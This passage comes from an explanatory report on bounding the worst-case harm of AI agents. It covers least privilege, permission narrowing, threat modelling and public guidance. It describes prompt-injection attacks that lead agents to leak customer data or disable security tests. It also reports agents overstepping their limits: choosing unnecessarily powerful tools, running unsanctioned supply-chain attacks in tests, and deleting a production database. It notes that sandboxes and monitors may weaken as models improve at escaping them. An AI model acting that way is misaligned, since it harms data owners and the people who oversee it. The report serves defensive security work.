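An outcome belongs in a category if it meets any one of that category's criteria, so its most serious harm determines its category. This avoids having to add injuries to dollars, and a small financial loss can't make a death look less serious. The table still involves judgements about how different harms compare, because it puts a death and a $10 million loss in the same category.

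Without the daily limit, the shop agent's refunds would become a Marginal loss after eight minutes and 20 seconds, Critical after about 83 minutes, and Catastrophic after about 14 hours. With the limit, they would remain Negligible for the first 49 days. So the category depends as much on how long the refunds go undetected as on the agent's access. The boundaries suit a defence department better than a shop, which might not survive a "Marginal" loss of $720,000. The standard allows organisations to use other definitions if they formally approve them.

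The customer records fit the table less well because it has no column for privacy. A leak would count only through fines and other costs, so a disclosure that ruined several customers' lives but cost the shop only $50,000 could be rated Negligible. An organisation could add a column, but it would then have to decide how many leaked records are as bad as a permanent disability.

The standard also notes that the probability of a software failure is hard to estimate, so for software it combines severity with how much control the software has, from autonomous control to none. The result determines how thoroughly engineers must analyse and test the software. Software that could cause a catastrophe before anyone had time to intervene gets the most scrutiny, including analysis of its code. This is similar to assessing an agent's maximum completed effect.

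Another way to combine several dimensions is to score whole combinations. CVSS, a common system for rating software vulnerabilities, reduces six groups of characteristics to a code, looks up the code's score in a table of 270 entries, and then adjusts that score. This lets the effect of one dimension depend on the others, which a simple weighted sum can't do, but someone still has to choose the scores in the table.

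A single scale is useful when an organisation has to choose between fixes. If the shop can restrict only email or refunds this month, it has to compare the two harms. The bounding argument also refers to "the worst listed outcome", which assumes that one outcome is worse than all the others. Without an agreed scale, the shop may have two outcomes that are each worse than the other in some respects. One agent could also cause both in the same run, so the worst result includes both the leaked records and the lost money.

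For deciding whether to deploy the agent at all, a short list of intolerable outcomes may be better. The shop might refuse to deploy any agent that could do one of these things without another person's decision:

- send more than 100 customers' records outside the shop
- lose more than $5,000 in a day
- delete order records that the shop can't restore

The closure procedure suits this kind of list because it shows whether an effect is possible. The shop agent can cause the first two effects on the list, so the shop shouldn't deploy it with its present access, and nobody has to decide which of the two is worse. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* similarly proposes that developers first identify the hazards in an agent's workflow and then turn them into enforceable rules about data flows and sequences of tool calls.

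The thresholds are still partly arbitrary. An agent that can send 99 records a day passes the first test but could leak nearly 3,000 in a month, so the shop should give that limit a longer period too. If the analyst rules out every outcome on a short list, the bounding argument shows only that the agent can't cause those harms. It doesn't put a ceiling on all harm, so someone should also read through the rest of the closure for serious effects that nobody thought to list.

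## Using the worst case to narrow permissions

The shop agent can cause two of the three outcomes that the shop has ruled intolerable, so the shop has to reduce the agent's access before deploying it. The usual guide is the principle of least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder set out in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Every program and every user should "operate using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job" (quoted in Shostack + Friends Blog, *Star Wars and the Principle of Least Privilege*, 2005). Their main aim was to limit the damage from an accident or error. They also expected fewer unintended uses of a privilege if fewer privileged programs interacted.

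### Needed access and tolerable harm

Worst-case analysis can lead to the opposite conclusion from least privilege about the same agent, because the analyst works out which outcomes the organisation can't tolerate rather than which permissions the task needs.

Suppose an agent runs a company's payroll. It has to pay 300 salaries a month and update bank details when employees change banks. It needs both permissions, so its access satisfies least privilege. But it could also replace every employee's account number with a stranger's and then send that stranger the whole month's wages.

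Now suppose a coding agent has administrator rights in a container with no network connection, no keys and only a copy of some public code. The company deletes the container after each run. The agent needs almost none of those rights, so this setup violates least privilege, but the worst the agent can do is damage a copy that the company will delete anyway.

The company should probably remove the coding agent's extra rights anyway, because doing so has little downside and somebody might later put a key in the container. But the payroll agent is the urgent problem, and an audit that checked only for least privilege would pass it and flag the coding agent.

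### Excess access in practice

Excess permissions are common in the systems that agents connect to. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites one vendor's finding that cloud identities used only 1% of their permissions, and a study of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows in which 99.8% had more privilege than they needed. Both figures are from 2023 or earlier, so they mostly describe ordinary software.

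Agents can use skills, which are add-ons that combine written instructions with optional code. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill called deep-work that records a user's working sessions and charts them. When a user asks for last week's chart, the skill only needs to read local records and draw the chart. But it also instructs the agent to send the report to somebody on Telegram, a messaging service, and to collect network settings and command history to send out.

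Wu and colleagues count an action as over-privileged if the user's request doesn't authorise it, or if the task still succeeds without it. Whether an action is excessive therefore depends on the task. Their software maps the actions in a skill's instructions and code, generates tasks that a user might request, and replays each task with a suspicious action removed. It flagged 6,590 (9.6%) of 68,312 working skills from public marketplaces as over-privileged. In a test on 200 hand-labelled skills, half of them over-privileged, its F1 score was 94.5%. Over-privileged skills are much rarer in the marketplaces, so false alarms probably make up a larger share of the 6,590 than of the skills flagged in the test.

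The software can also rewrite a skill so that an excessive action runs only when the task calls for it. This cut excessive actions by 88.6%, and the agents still completed every legitimate task tested. Rewriting a skill doesn't guarantee a limit on harm, though, because some excessive actions still ran and the agent keeps all its credentials.

An organisation might leave powerful tools in place because it expects a good model to choose the weakest one that works. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested this expectation on 11 models in 544 simulated scenarios. Each scenario offered three lower-privilege tools and three higher-privilege ones, and two language models and then human reviewers checked that any of the six could complete the task. The agent had up to five turns, and the lower-privilege tools sometimes returned a temporary fault unrelated to permissions,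 such as a connection error. Yang and colleagues counted a failure whenever an agent used a higher-privilege tool before trying all three lower-privilege ones.

Six of the 11 models failed in more than 30% of scenarios. The worst, Qwen3-8B, failed in 64.9%, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. GPT-5.2 chose a higher-privilege tool first in only five scenarios, but it switched to one in 13 more after one weaker tool failed and in another 35 after two failed. A human engineer might also try a stronger tool after two failures, so "over-privileged" is a harsh label for some of these cases. The pattern still matters to an analyst because an ordinary network fault can lead an agent to use a permission it normally wouldn't.

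General safety training didn't solve the problem. One method cut Qwen2.5-7B's harmful-behaviour score from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the model's use of unnecessarily powerful tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Instructions to prefer weaker tools helped less once the errors began. Training aimed specifically at the use of unnecessarily powerful tools worked better and brought Qwen3-8B's rate down to 27.0%. None of these methods changed the worst case, because the powerful tool was still available in every scenario.

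### Five changes, in order

An analyst who finds an intolerable outcome can try five changes, listed here with the most dependable first: remove a permission, narrow its scope, cap its rate or amount, make its effect reversible, or require independent approval. The first three work whatever the model does, even if nobody is watching. Reversal works only if somebody notices the harm in time, and approval works only if the approver refuses harmful requests.

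The table applies the changes to the shop agent one after another, so each row includes the changes above it.

| Change | What the shop does | Worst leak of customer data | Worst refund loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Keeps the present access | 40,000 records to a stranger | $12,000 a minute until the account is empty |
| Remove a permission | Stops the database role reading dates of birth | 40,000 records without dates of birth | Same |
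| Narrow the scope | Restricts every tool to the customer who wrote the ticket | That customer's record, sent to the address on the account | Same rate, but only to customers who have written in |
| Cap the amount | Limits refunds to $2,000 a day across all copies of the agent | Same | $2,000 a day |
| Make it reversible | Holds each refund for 24 hours so that staff can cancel it | Same | Nothing if staff check in time, otherwise $2,000 a day |
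| Require a decision | Has a person approve every refund after the day's first $500 | Same | $500 a day without a second decision, or $2,000 if the approver accepts everything |

The agent never needs a date of birth to answer a ticket, so the shop loses nothing by removing access to it. This makes a leak less useful to a fraudster, but the leak is still intolerable. Removing `issue_refund` would have a much larger effect, but staff would have to issue every refund themselves.

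Narrowing the scope solves most of the data problem. Each tool's code now takes the customer from the current ticket, whatever the model supplies, so the agent can't use the tools to collect other people's records. The shop should identify customers by their login, because otherwise a stranger could write in under somebody else's name. Someone who steals a customer's login could still get that customer's record.

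The limit is stronger if the database also enforces it, because the tool's code could have a bug. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* recommends giving an agent temporary credentials that cover only the current task and expire after 15 to 60 minutes. It also recommends a permission boundary, which caps the agent's permissions even if somebody later loosens the agent's own policy.

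Narrowing the permission changes who can receive refunds but not how much the shop can lose, so the shop also needs the daily cap. It may have to build the cap itself. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and identified the lack of limits on the combined effect of many permitted actions as one of the two main gaps in how systems authorise agents.

The 24-hour hold is useful only if the agent can't shorten it. Holding emails would be less practical, since customers expect quick replies.

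Approval steps are an old idea. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary includes the "prescript", a rule that lets a person judge whether access is necessary before the system permits it. Microsoft's July 2026 guidance recommends extra approval for high-impact actions such as deleting data, exporting it or changing privileges. At the shop, the approver should look at the original ticket and order, because the agent's summary might repeat an attacker's claims.

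After all five changes, the agent can no longer cause any outcome on the shop's list through its own permissions, although a false note could still mislead the finance clerk.

The order is a rule of thumb, and it sometimes makes sense to skip ahead. A rate cap can't prevent an outcome that takes a single call, such as deleting a database. The payroll agent needs both of its permissions, and a cap on total wages would still let it send all the wages to a thief. Its company could instead have a person confirm each new bank account with the employee before the agent can pay into it.

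### What narrowing does to attacks and to ordinary tasks

Restrictions can also prevent an agent from doing its job. Iyer and Babu measured both effects for a method called risk-aware causal gating, which gives the agent a risky tool only when the task needs it and a trusted step has authorised it. For example, `send_email` stays unavailable until a trusted step has confirmed the recipient. Before each action, the software looks for the route to the goal with the lowest score:

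score = number of steps + λ × total risk of the tools used

A low-risk tool adds 0 to the total risk, a medium-risk tool adds 1 and a high-risk tool adds 4. The operator chooses λ, which sets how many extra steps are worth taking to avoid a risky tool. The software then offers the agent only the next tool on the chosen route and withholds it if the authorisation is missing.

The attack test had 80 tasks in which a risky tool looked useful too early, with three versions of a malicious instruction for each. Iyer and Babu used a simple program as the agent and made it obey the instruction whenever the targeted tool was available. With all tools available, every attack succeeded. When the software picked the shortest route and ignored risk, 25% of attacks succeeded. With gating and λ set to 2, none succeeded, and the agent still completed all its tasks. Tests with seven language models produced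 the same success rates of 25% and zero. The 25% rate reflects the benchmark's design, because 20 of the 80 tasks contained a shortcut through a risky tool.

A badly chosen λ blocked a lot of ordinary work. With λ at 0.5, half the tasks that required authorisation failed. At that setting, a high-risk tool adds only 2 to a route's score, so a short route through that tool can beat a longer authorised one. The software then chose the short route and withheld the tool, which left the agent stuck.

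Gating also removes only part of the worst case. Once the trusted step has confirmed the recipient, the agent has `send_email` and can put the wrong information in the message. Iyer and Babu acknowledge that their method doesn't prevent this misuse and that it fails if an attacker can forge the confirmation. An analyst should therefore keep email on the list for every task that might unlock it.

*Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) compared several restrictions on the same tasks. Before the agent reads any outside text, a language model turns the user's request into a plan that lists the tools the task should need, limits on the values passed to them, and the order of the steps. Ordinary code then checks each tool call against the plan and blocks or flags any that don't fit.

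Shavit, of the security company Silverfort, applied these checks to recorded runs of a 2024 version of GPT-4o. The runs came from AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, messaging, travel and banking tasks with prompt injections. These are the results for 76 tasks that Shavit had set aside for testing:

| Restriction | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks with a blocked call | Ordinary tasks with a blocked or flagged call |
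|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | None | None |
| Planned tools only | 9.6% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| Planned tools and values | 4.3% | 16.2% | 32.9% |
| Planned tools, values and order | 2.0% | 31.1% | 40.4% |
| Planned tools and values, with local reads exempt | 4.3% | 8.8% | 25.4% |

In these figures, an attack counts as stopped if the checks blocked or flagged its first harmful call, ignoring calls that only read the user's own data. Limiting the tools accounted for most of the stopped attacks, which supports trying tool removal first. Enforcing the order stopped about two more attacks per hundred but nearly doubled the share of ordinary tasks with a blocked call.

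Exempting local reads, such as searches of the user's own email, made the checks less disruptive without letting more attacks succeed. Shavit reasons that a malicious read does no harm until the agent writes or sends something, and the checks still cover those actions. Fetching a web page, however, can send out stolen data in the page's address. When Shavit exempted that tool as well, the share of attacks that succeeded under the strictest plan rose from 2.0% to 5.8%.

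The exemption is harder to justify in a worst-case analysis. Reads can disclose data too, and even the strictest checks allowed 10.6% of the malicious calls.

Replaying old runs also distorts the results, because a live agent might respond to a blocked call by finding another way to cause harm or to finish an honest task. Shavit tried a small live test with GPT-5.2, but none of the 20 attacks succeeded even without a defence, so the test couldn't show whether the restrictions helped.

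AgentDojo's own tool filter does have live results with the older model. It uses a language model to select the relevant tools before the agent starts. With the filter, attacks succeeded 6.5% of the time. The agent completed 69.7% of ordinary tasks, compared with 67.1% when it had every tool, so removing tools for each task did not reduce task completion in that benchmark.

Limiting each task to the tools in its plan doesn't necessarily lower the worst case for the whole deployment. Shavit's plans allowed about four tools on average, out of 11 to 28, so each task exposed far fewer than the full set. But different tasks need different tools, and the model that writes the plans may include an unnecessary one by mistake. Unless the owner has also set a fixed limit, the analyst has to count every tool that any plan might contain.

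### When the agent's needs change

At least 15% of the ordinary tasks in Shavit's test needed a tool that the plan had left out. This supports a general objection to least privilege for agents, which is that nobody can know what an agent will need until it is already working.

Parkinson and colleagues illustrate the objection with a coding assistant connected to GitHub. The assistant needs two read-only tools to summarise the open issues in one repository. With a common type of broad access token, it has about 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes, and they work on every repository the user can access. A token restricted to reading that repository would be much safer. But the user's next task might be to fix code, which requires write access, and the one after that might involve another repository.

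Teams often give agents more access than they need. Microsoft describes agents that start with read access, take on the job of fixing the problems they find, and then receive a broad role that nobody later reduces. AWS warns against widening permissions after each access error without first checking whether the agent's request was legitimate.

The alternative is to grant extra access during the task and withdraw it afterwards, as Microsoft and AWS both recommend. Parkinson and colleagues propose a more detailed scheme, "elastic least privilege", in which the agent also sees the cost of the access it requests.

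The agent starts with a small baseline of permissions. Its owner sets an envelope, which is the most the agent may ever request. Within the envelope, a ceiling forbids dangerous combinations in one session, such as all three properties in Meta's Rule of Two. A session that has read private data still counts as having access to it after the permission expires, because the data may still be in the model's context.

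Each extra permission is a lease with a time limit, and the agent pays for it from a budget that refills. The cost per minute is

cost = s × (h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + …)

The weight w is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The multiplier h rises when the agent has made many recent requests. The multiplier s rises as the session gets closer to a forbidden combination:

s = 1 / (1 − φ)

Here φ is the share of the combination's properties that the session already has. For a combination of three properties, s is 1.5 when the session has one and 3 when it has two, and the system always refuses the third.

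In the worked example, the budget holds 600 units and refills at five units a minute. An agent repairing public code first takes only read access, which uses 1.5 units a minute. It requests write access after six minutes, when it knows what to change, and gives up both permissions six minutes later. The repair uses 93 units. Taking both permissions for 20 minutes at the start would have used 240.

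In another task, the agent reads a public issue containing hidden instructions to publish the user's private code. It requests access to one private repository a minute and gets eight of the user's 48 before the remaining budget is too small for a ninth. When the budget runs out, the system withdraws access to all eight. By then, the agent has had access to each for 11 to 18 minutes. The ceiling blocks the agent's attempt to publish because the session already contains both untrusted text and private data.

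The scheme guarantees a limit on the extra access an agent can hold over time. If E(t) is the total weight of its extra permissions at time t, then over a period of T minutes

∫ E(t) dt ≤ starting budget + refill rate × T + any top-ups the owner approves

With the example's numbers and no top-ups, the limit for an hour is 600 + 5 × 60 = 900. That would cover write access to at most five repositories for the whole hour, and the multipliers would usually reduce the number of repositories.

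This guarantee is weaker than it looks, because harm doesn't depend much on how long the agent holds a permission. Parkinson and colleagues note that a disclosure can take seconds. Under their settings, an agent could gain access to one private repository every half hour and give it up after a minute. Each access would use less than four units of the budget, which would refill by up to 150 units before the next one, so the agent could read all 48 repositories within a day. The ceiling would still prevent it from publishing them in that session.

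A worst-case analyst should therefore count everything in the envelope except the combinations that the ceiling forbids. Counting only the baseline would greatly understate what the agent could do. If misuse of a permission could not be undone, Parkinson and colleagues advise putting that permission under the ceiling or requiring approval for each use.

The scheme is a proposal, and its example comes from a short simulation. It also assumes, among other things, that the agent can act only through the system that grants access. Nobody has yet shown that agents would choose cheaper permissions when they see the prices.

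### Refused work and approval fatigue

Granting access in steps creates more chances for the agent to be refused something it needs. Under the ceiling, an agent that has read untrusted text and private code can't write to a public repository, even if the user wants it to publish some of that code. The user would have to approve an exception or have a trusted process clean the material for a new session. An attacker can also delay legitimate work by wasting the agent's budget on pointless requests.

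A second model can reduce wrongful refusals. Shavit had one review the flagged calls without showing it any text the tools had returned, so hidden instructions in that text couldn't reach it. With local reads exempt and only tools and values restricted, the share of ordinary tasks with a blocked or flagged call fell from 27.6% to 21.1% in the single set of plans tested. The reviewer released none of the 226 harmful calls it reviewed, and typically took 3.6 seconds per decision. Shavit didn't test attacks designed to fool the reviewer, so a worst-case analysis can't assume that it would always refuse harmful calls.

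Asking a person for permission also has drawbacks. Parkinson and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Most of those requests may have been legitimate, so the figure alone isn't proof of carelessness. But someone who almost always has good reason to approve gets little practice at refusing, and may grant broad access to avoid further interruptions.

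Parkinson and colleagues propose asking owners for permission less often and combining related requests. In their example of the attack on private code, the owner gets one message asking for access to 22 private repositories when the agent should be summarising public issues. That is much easier to recognise as suspicious than 22 separate prompts, but they leave it to future studies to test whether owners would refuse more often.

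## How access analysis differs from threat modelling

In access analysis, an analyst can cap refunds or narrow a credential without knowing why an agent might misbehave. In threat modelling, a team starts by working out who or what might do harm, and by which path. Common techniques include STRIDE, attack trees and attack graphs.

### STRIDE, attack trees and attack graphs

A team using STRIDE, Microsoft's threat modelling method, draws a diagram of a system's parts and the data that passes between them. It then checks each part for six kinds of threat, whose initials spell the method's name.

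| Threat | Meaning | Example at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretending to be someone else | A stranger writes in under a customer's name |
| Tampering | Changing data or code without permission | A supplier alters the code behind `send_email` |
| Repudiation | Denying an action that nobody can prove | The payment log doesn't record which ticket led to a refund |
| Information disclosure | Revealing data to the wrong person | A ticket with hidden instructions leads the agent to email out records |
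| Denial of service | Making a system unavailable | Someone submits thousands of tickets, so real customers wait |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining permissions one shouldn't have | A customer uses the agent to look up other people's records |

STRIDE helps a team to remember kinds of threat, but it doesn't show how an attacker would combine several steps. For that, the team can draw an attack tree, which has the attacker's goal at the top and the ways of reaching it below. Suppose the goal is a copy of the shop's customer table, and the team has guessed what each step would cost:

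- bribe an employee who can export the table ($20,000)
- get onto the shop's network ($10,000) and steal the database password ($5,000)
- write a ticket with hidden instructions ($0) and find a wording that the model follows ($500)

The attacker adds up the steps within a method and picks the cheapest method:

cost = min(20,000, 10,000 + 5,000, 0 + 500) = $500

If the shop stops the agent from sending records outside, the cheapest attack costs $15,000. The tree therefore shows which defence would raise the attacker's costs most, if the guesses are about right. The $500 guess is the least certain, because it changes with every new model and kind of attack.

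An attack graph starts from the attacker's present position. Each step has conditions that must hold before it and a result that may make further steps possible. This one starts with an outsider who has noticed a flaw in the shop's web server:

| What the attacker needs | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|
| A connection to the web server and its unrepaired flaw | Control of the server |
| Control of the server, where the harness keeps the email key | The email key |
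| The email key | The ability to send messages in the shop's name |

Parisel points out that each link in an attack graph rests on explicit conditions and changes of state, whereas a permission map can include links that no real workflow follows. An attack graph is therefore better evidence that a particular attack would work.

The closure procedure also works step by step, but it starts from the agent's own permissions. The analyst assumes that the agent misbehaves and works out only what follows, whereas someone building an attack graph that runs through the agent must also establish how an attacker would get it to misbehave.

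### Both methods on the shop agent

Applied to the shop agent with its original access, both methods would probably find the ticket that leads the agent to email out the customer table. Threat modelling would also turn up problems that an inventory of the agent's access leaves out:

- An outsider could steal the email key from the harness's server and use it without the agent. The agent can't read the key, so the theft isn't among the agent's effects.
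- The shop might be unable to prove which ticket led to a refund. A missing record isn't something the agent does.
- A flood of tickets could keep the agent from helping anybody, which is harm done to the agent's service and not by it.
- A dishonest customer has an obvious motive to seek refunds, so the shop should look for fraud there first.

Access analysis has its own additions:

- The model could misread a ticket and refund the same order 60 times in a minute. None of the STRIDE categories fits this well, because nobody is attacking.
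- The agent could email out other customers' tickets. A team that took `read_ticket` at its description, "fetches the current ticket", would not draw that flow of data.
- The refund loss could reach $12,000 a minute until the account is empty. "Fraudulent refund" in a threat model could equally mean $200.
- The leak of the customer table stays on the list even if the shop blocks every known form of prompt injection, because the analyst never needed to know how the leak would start.

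A careful threat-modelling team could find everything in the second list. OpenAI wants threat models to cover agents that are mistaken as well as agents that read malicious text. But a team that starts from attackers tends to find attacks, so it's worth also starting from the agent's access, which tends to reveal what the agent can do.

### Joining the two

OpenAI's guide of August 2026 recommends considering reach and blast radius alongside threat modelling, and its example of a coding agent combines them. A developer asks the agent to fix a bug in a private code repository. The agent can read the code, run company-approved tests, and submit a draft change for review. It has no authority to bypass security controls or put code into production. However, the repository contains text instructing it to install an unapproved software package and switch off a security test.

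The threat model describes the path an attack could take, from text that anyone with access to the repository might have written, through the agent, to the company's software. The access analysis shows where that path ends, based on what the agent can complete if it obeys the text. In OpenAI's example, repository rules block the unsafe changes, and the agent can propose a fix but can't merge it into the product. Limits on network traffic help contain the attempt, and logs help staff investigate it. The agent may still waste time or propose something harmful, but the harm doesn't reach production.

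That conclusion depends on where the tests run. If the tests can use a production key, as in the build-system example, the agent doesn't need to merge anything. A team that traced only the path through review and merging would miss this. An analyst using the closure procedure would find it if the key was on their list.

So the analyst can start with the worst outcomes, and the threat-modelling team can then look for paths to each one and the control that should interrupt each path. An outcome stays on the list even if it has no known path. If the team finds a path that leads to none of the listed outcomes, such as the theft of the email key, somebody should widen the analysis beyond the agent.

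Published lists of threats can help with the search for paths. The *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* from OWASP (2025), a non-profit known for its lists of common software weaknesses, has three entries that bear directly on access: tool misuse, privilege abuse and cascading failures. The definitions below of the first two follow TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*, and the definition of the third follows Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic Top 10 Survival Guide*.

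| Entry | What goes wrong | What the access analyst checks |
|---|---|---|
| Tool misuse and exploitation | An agent misuses a legitimate tool because of an unclear prompt, excess privilege or malicious input | What the tools can do together |
| Identity and privilege abuse | An agent reuses, extends or leaks access that it has inherited | What each credential permits, and whose access it carries |
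| Cascading failures | One fault or malicious event spreads through linked agents | Every agent and program that acts on the output |

These checks correspond to the third, second and fifth premises of the bounding argument. The entries describe how things go wrong but not how badly. At the shop, "tool misuse" could mean one undeserved refund or the loss of the whole customer table.

Cascading failures are the hardest of these to analyse. Reid and colleagues describe three arrangements, and the analyst can follow a cascade in the simplest, where one organisation governs every agent. Following one is harder when several organisations share a platform under agreed rules, and hardest on the open internet, where no central authority governs the agents.

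### What public bodies advise

Government advice in 2026 draws on both methods. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners published guidance on agentic AI in May. According to Mondaq's *Multi Agency Guidance On Securing Agentic AI Systems*, the guidance lists excess privilege first among five categories of risk and advises organisations to begin with clearly defined, low-risk tasks. *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security* (Edwards, 2026) adds that the agencies want organisations to keep assessing agents against evolving threat models.

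In *The First Federal Guidance on AI Agents Is Here*, Kovalsky, who works for the security vendor Netskope, reads the guidance as having one core instruction, which is to know exactly what an agent can reach before granting it access, and to revisit that inventory as the access changes. Kovalsky goes too far in calling this a federal "requirement", since the guidance makes recommendations, but the instruction is a fair summary of the first step in access analysis.

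In the United States, much of the work falls to the standards agency NIST. Early in 2026, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) asked the public for advice on securing agents. *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems* covers both prompt injection and models that cause harm without an attacker, and asks for ways to constrain and monitor an agent's access. In September, an executive order directed federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". By October, NIST was publishing under the name of a Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which appears to be CAISI renamed.

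On 16 October, CAISSI and two US security agencies published ten practices for handling incidents with agents. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the practices are voluntary and mainly concern organisations that train and test highly capable agents. The practices advise operators to give an agent only the access its task needs, and to let it connect only to approved network addresses through a monitored gateway. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* quotes the agencies' advice to design controls "with the expectation that SI agents will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities".

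The practices define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker instructed. If the shop agent emailed out the customer table by its own error, that could count as a control incident, but the same leak would not count if the agent were following instructions in a ticket. The distinction helps determine what to repair, but an access analyst has to list the leak in both cases.

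A co-founder of the security company Mitiga objects in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the practices recommend monitoring the model, harness, host and network but omit the tokens and grants through which a deployed agent acts. The objection is reasonable for a company like the shop, because the payment system's own log would show every refund made with the agent's credential, whatever the harness recorded.

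NIST followed on 27 October with ten principles for agent identity. As Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises them, an agent's access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and what an agent may do should be separate from what it decides to try. NIST acknowledges that existing standards and technology don't fully meet all ten.

### The dispute over likelihood

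An organisation that judged agents only by their worst outcome would reject many useful ones. The payroll agent described earlier could send a month's wages to a thief, but so could the employee who did the job before it. Companies hire payroll staff anyway, because theft is rare. A company that spends its whole security budget on preventing the largest conceivable loss may also do nothing about smaller losses that happen every week. If 50 of its agents could each delete the same database, their worst cases are identical, so the company can't use them to decide which agent to fix first. People persuaded by these arguments would multiply severity by probability, as banks do with loans.

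The opposing view is that nobody can estimate the probability well enough to rely on it. Suppose the shop tries its agent on n tickets and sees no leak. If the chance of a leak on each ticket is p, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest p that the trial hasn't ruled out with 95% confidence:

p ≈ 3 / n

After 1,000 clean tickets, p could still be as high as 0.3%. If the shop handles 2,000 tickets a month, that would mean six leaks a month. To show that the agent would leak less than once a year on average, the shop would need about 72,000 clean tickets, or three years' worth. Even then, the result would hold only if future tickets resembled past ones, and an attacker would deliberately send different ones.

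Tests by different organisations can also rank the same models in opposite orders. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) describes simulations by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) that were designed to provoke attacks outside the assigned scope. GPT-6 Astra carried out such attacks in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off for Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in the company's tests of web browsing and office work, Astra was significantly less likely than Sol to make unauthorised transactions, lose data or get round controls.

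Both results may be correct, because a model can behave well in an office task and badly in a hacking exercise. Neither result gives the shop the probability that its own agent will behave badly.

The comparison with payroll staff is also weaker than it looks. An employee who steals the wages risks prison. And while one employee's dishonesty doesn't spread to the rest of the department, a flaw in a model may simultaneously affect every agent that runs on it.

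The two sides disagree less if they separate common, small harms from rare, large ones. The shop can count how often its agent wrongly refunds $20 and use that record to decide whether the agent is worth having. It can't learn the rate of customer-table leaks this way, because even one leak would be intolerable. Probability is a sensible guide where an organisation can tolerate the harms that occur while it learns how often they happen. For the outcomes on its intolerable list, the shop should rely on limits on what the agent can do.

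### The worst credible case

Many organisations will want a compromise between these positions, and a common one is to plan for the worst credible case, meaning the worst outcome that a sensible person believes could really happen. OpenAI's guide partly takes this approach. It tells companies to document "credible" failures and abuses, but it defines blast radius once as the harm "still possible" after controls and once as the "plausible" harm that remains. The two definitions can give quite different answers. The shop's finance clerk could possibly pay out $1 million because of a false note, but few people would find that plausible.

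Dropping cases that don't seem credible makes the list shorter and easier to act on, but it is risky because people judge credibility by what they have already seen. Leaking all 40,000 customer records takes more than 40,000 tool calls. An analyst who had watched early agents lose track after a few dozen steps might have dismissed that as not credible and planned for a leak of 50 records.

Even specialists can misjudge what the next model will do. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives Astra's median time as 15.4 hours and says the older GPT-5.6 Sol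 failed every time.

The test conditions favoured the model. AISI had disabled the model's safeguards, no human defenders were watching, and a mistake in the network's router gave the model a better starting position than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. His agency nevertheless advised companies to treat any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as out of date.

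A list of what the agent's permissions allow doesn't change when an organisation switches to a new model, but a judgement about what is credible might. An organisation that plans for the worst credible case therefore has to review that judgement with every new model, even if the agent's access stays the same. It should also record each outcome it excludes and why. Some reasons, such as "the account never holds more than $300,000", are facts that somebody can check, while others, such as "the model would never do that", are predictions about conduct.

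### Whether good conduct counts as a control

Giving a well-behaved model no credit seems unfair. Good conduct prevents harm every day, and a company that ignored it would have no reason to pay for a safer model. Companies also rely on people to behave well, such as the reviewer who approves a code change.

A control is supposed to work when something else fails. Worst-case analysis assumes that the agent misbehaves, so the agent's good behaviour can't be what limits the damage. A careful reviewer can still limit it, because the reviewer may refuse a change after the agent has gone wrong.

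OpenAI similarly distinguishes enforced controls, such as a payment limit, from advisory checks, such as a second model that recommends sending a case to a person. It says advisory checks should never be the only protection against an effect that must not happen automatically. NIST, as quoted by Biometric Update, says that "guardrails alone are insufficient". *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026), which reports AISI's simulations, concludes that companies increasingly need defences beyond the model's training, such as sandboxing and monitoring.

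A model's conduct should therefore affect estimates of how often harm is likely to occur, but not of how bad it could get. The shop has good reason to choose the model that follows fewer malicious tickets, but doing so doesn't justify raising the daily refund limit.

How well enforced controls work also depends partly on the model. According to Help Net Security, AISI warns that sandboxes and monitoring could become less reliable as models get better at escaping and harder to oversee. An analyst who counts a sandbox as a limit should therefore have evidence that it can contain the model now running inside it, not just earlier models.

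## False assurance from an incomplete or outdated list

An analyst who relies on enforced limits needs an accurate list of what the agent can reach. The second premise of the bounding argument requires the list to include every channel and the permissions behind it, and the fourth requires the list to stay correct while the agent runs. When an agent deleted PocketOS's production database in April 2026, it used a permission that a reasonable-looking list could easily have left out.

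### What happened at PocketOS

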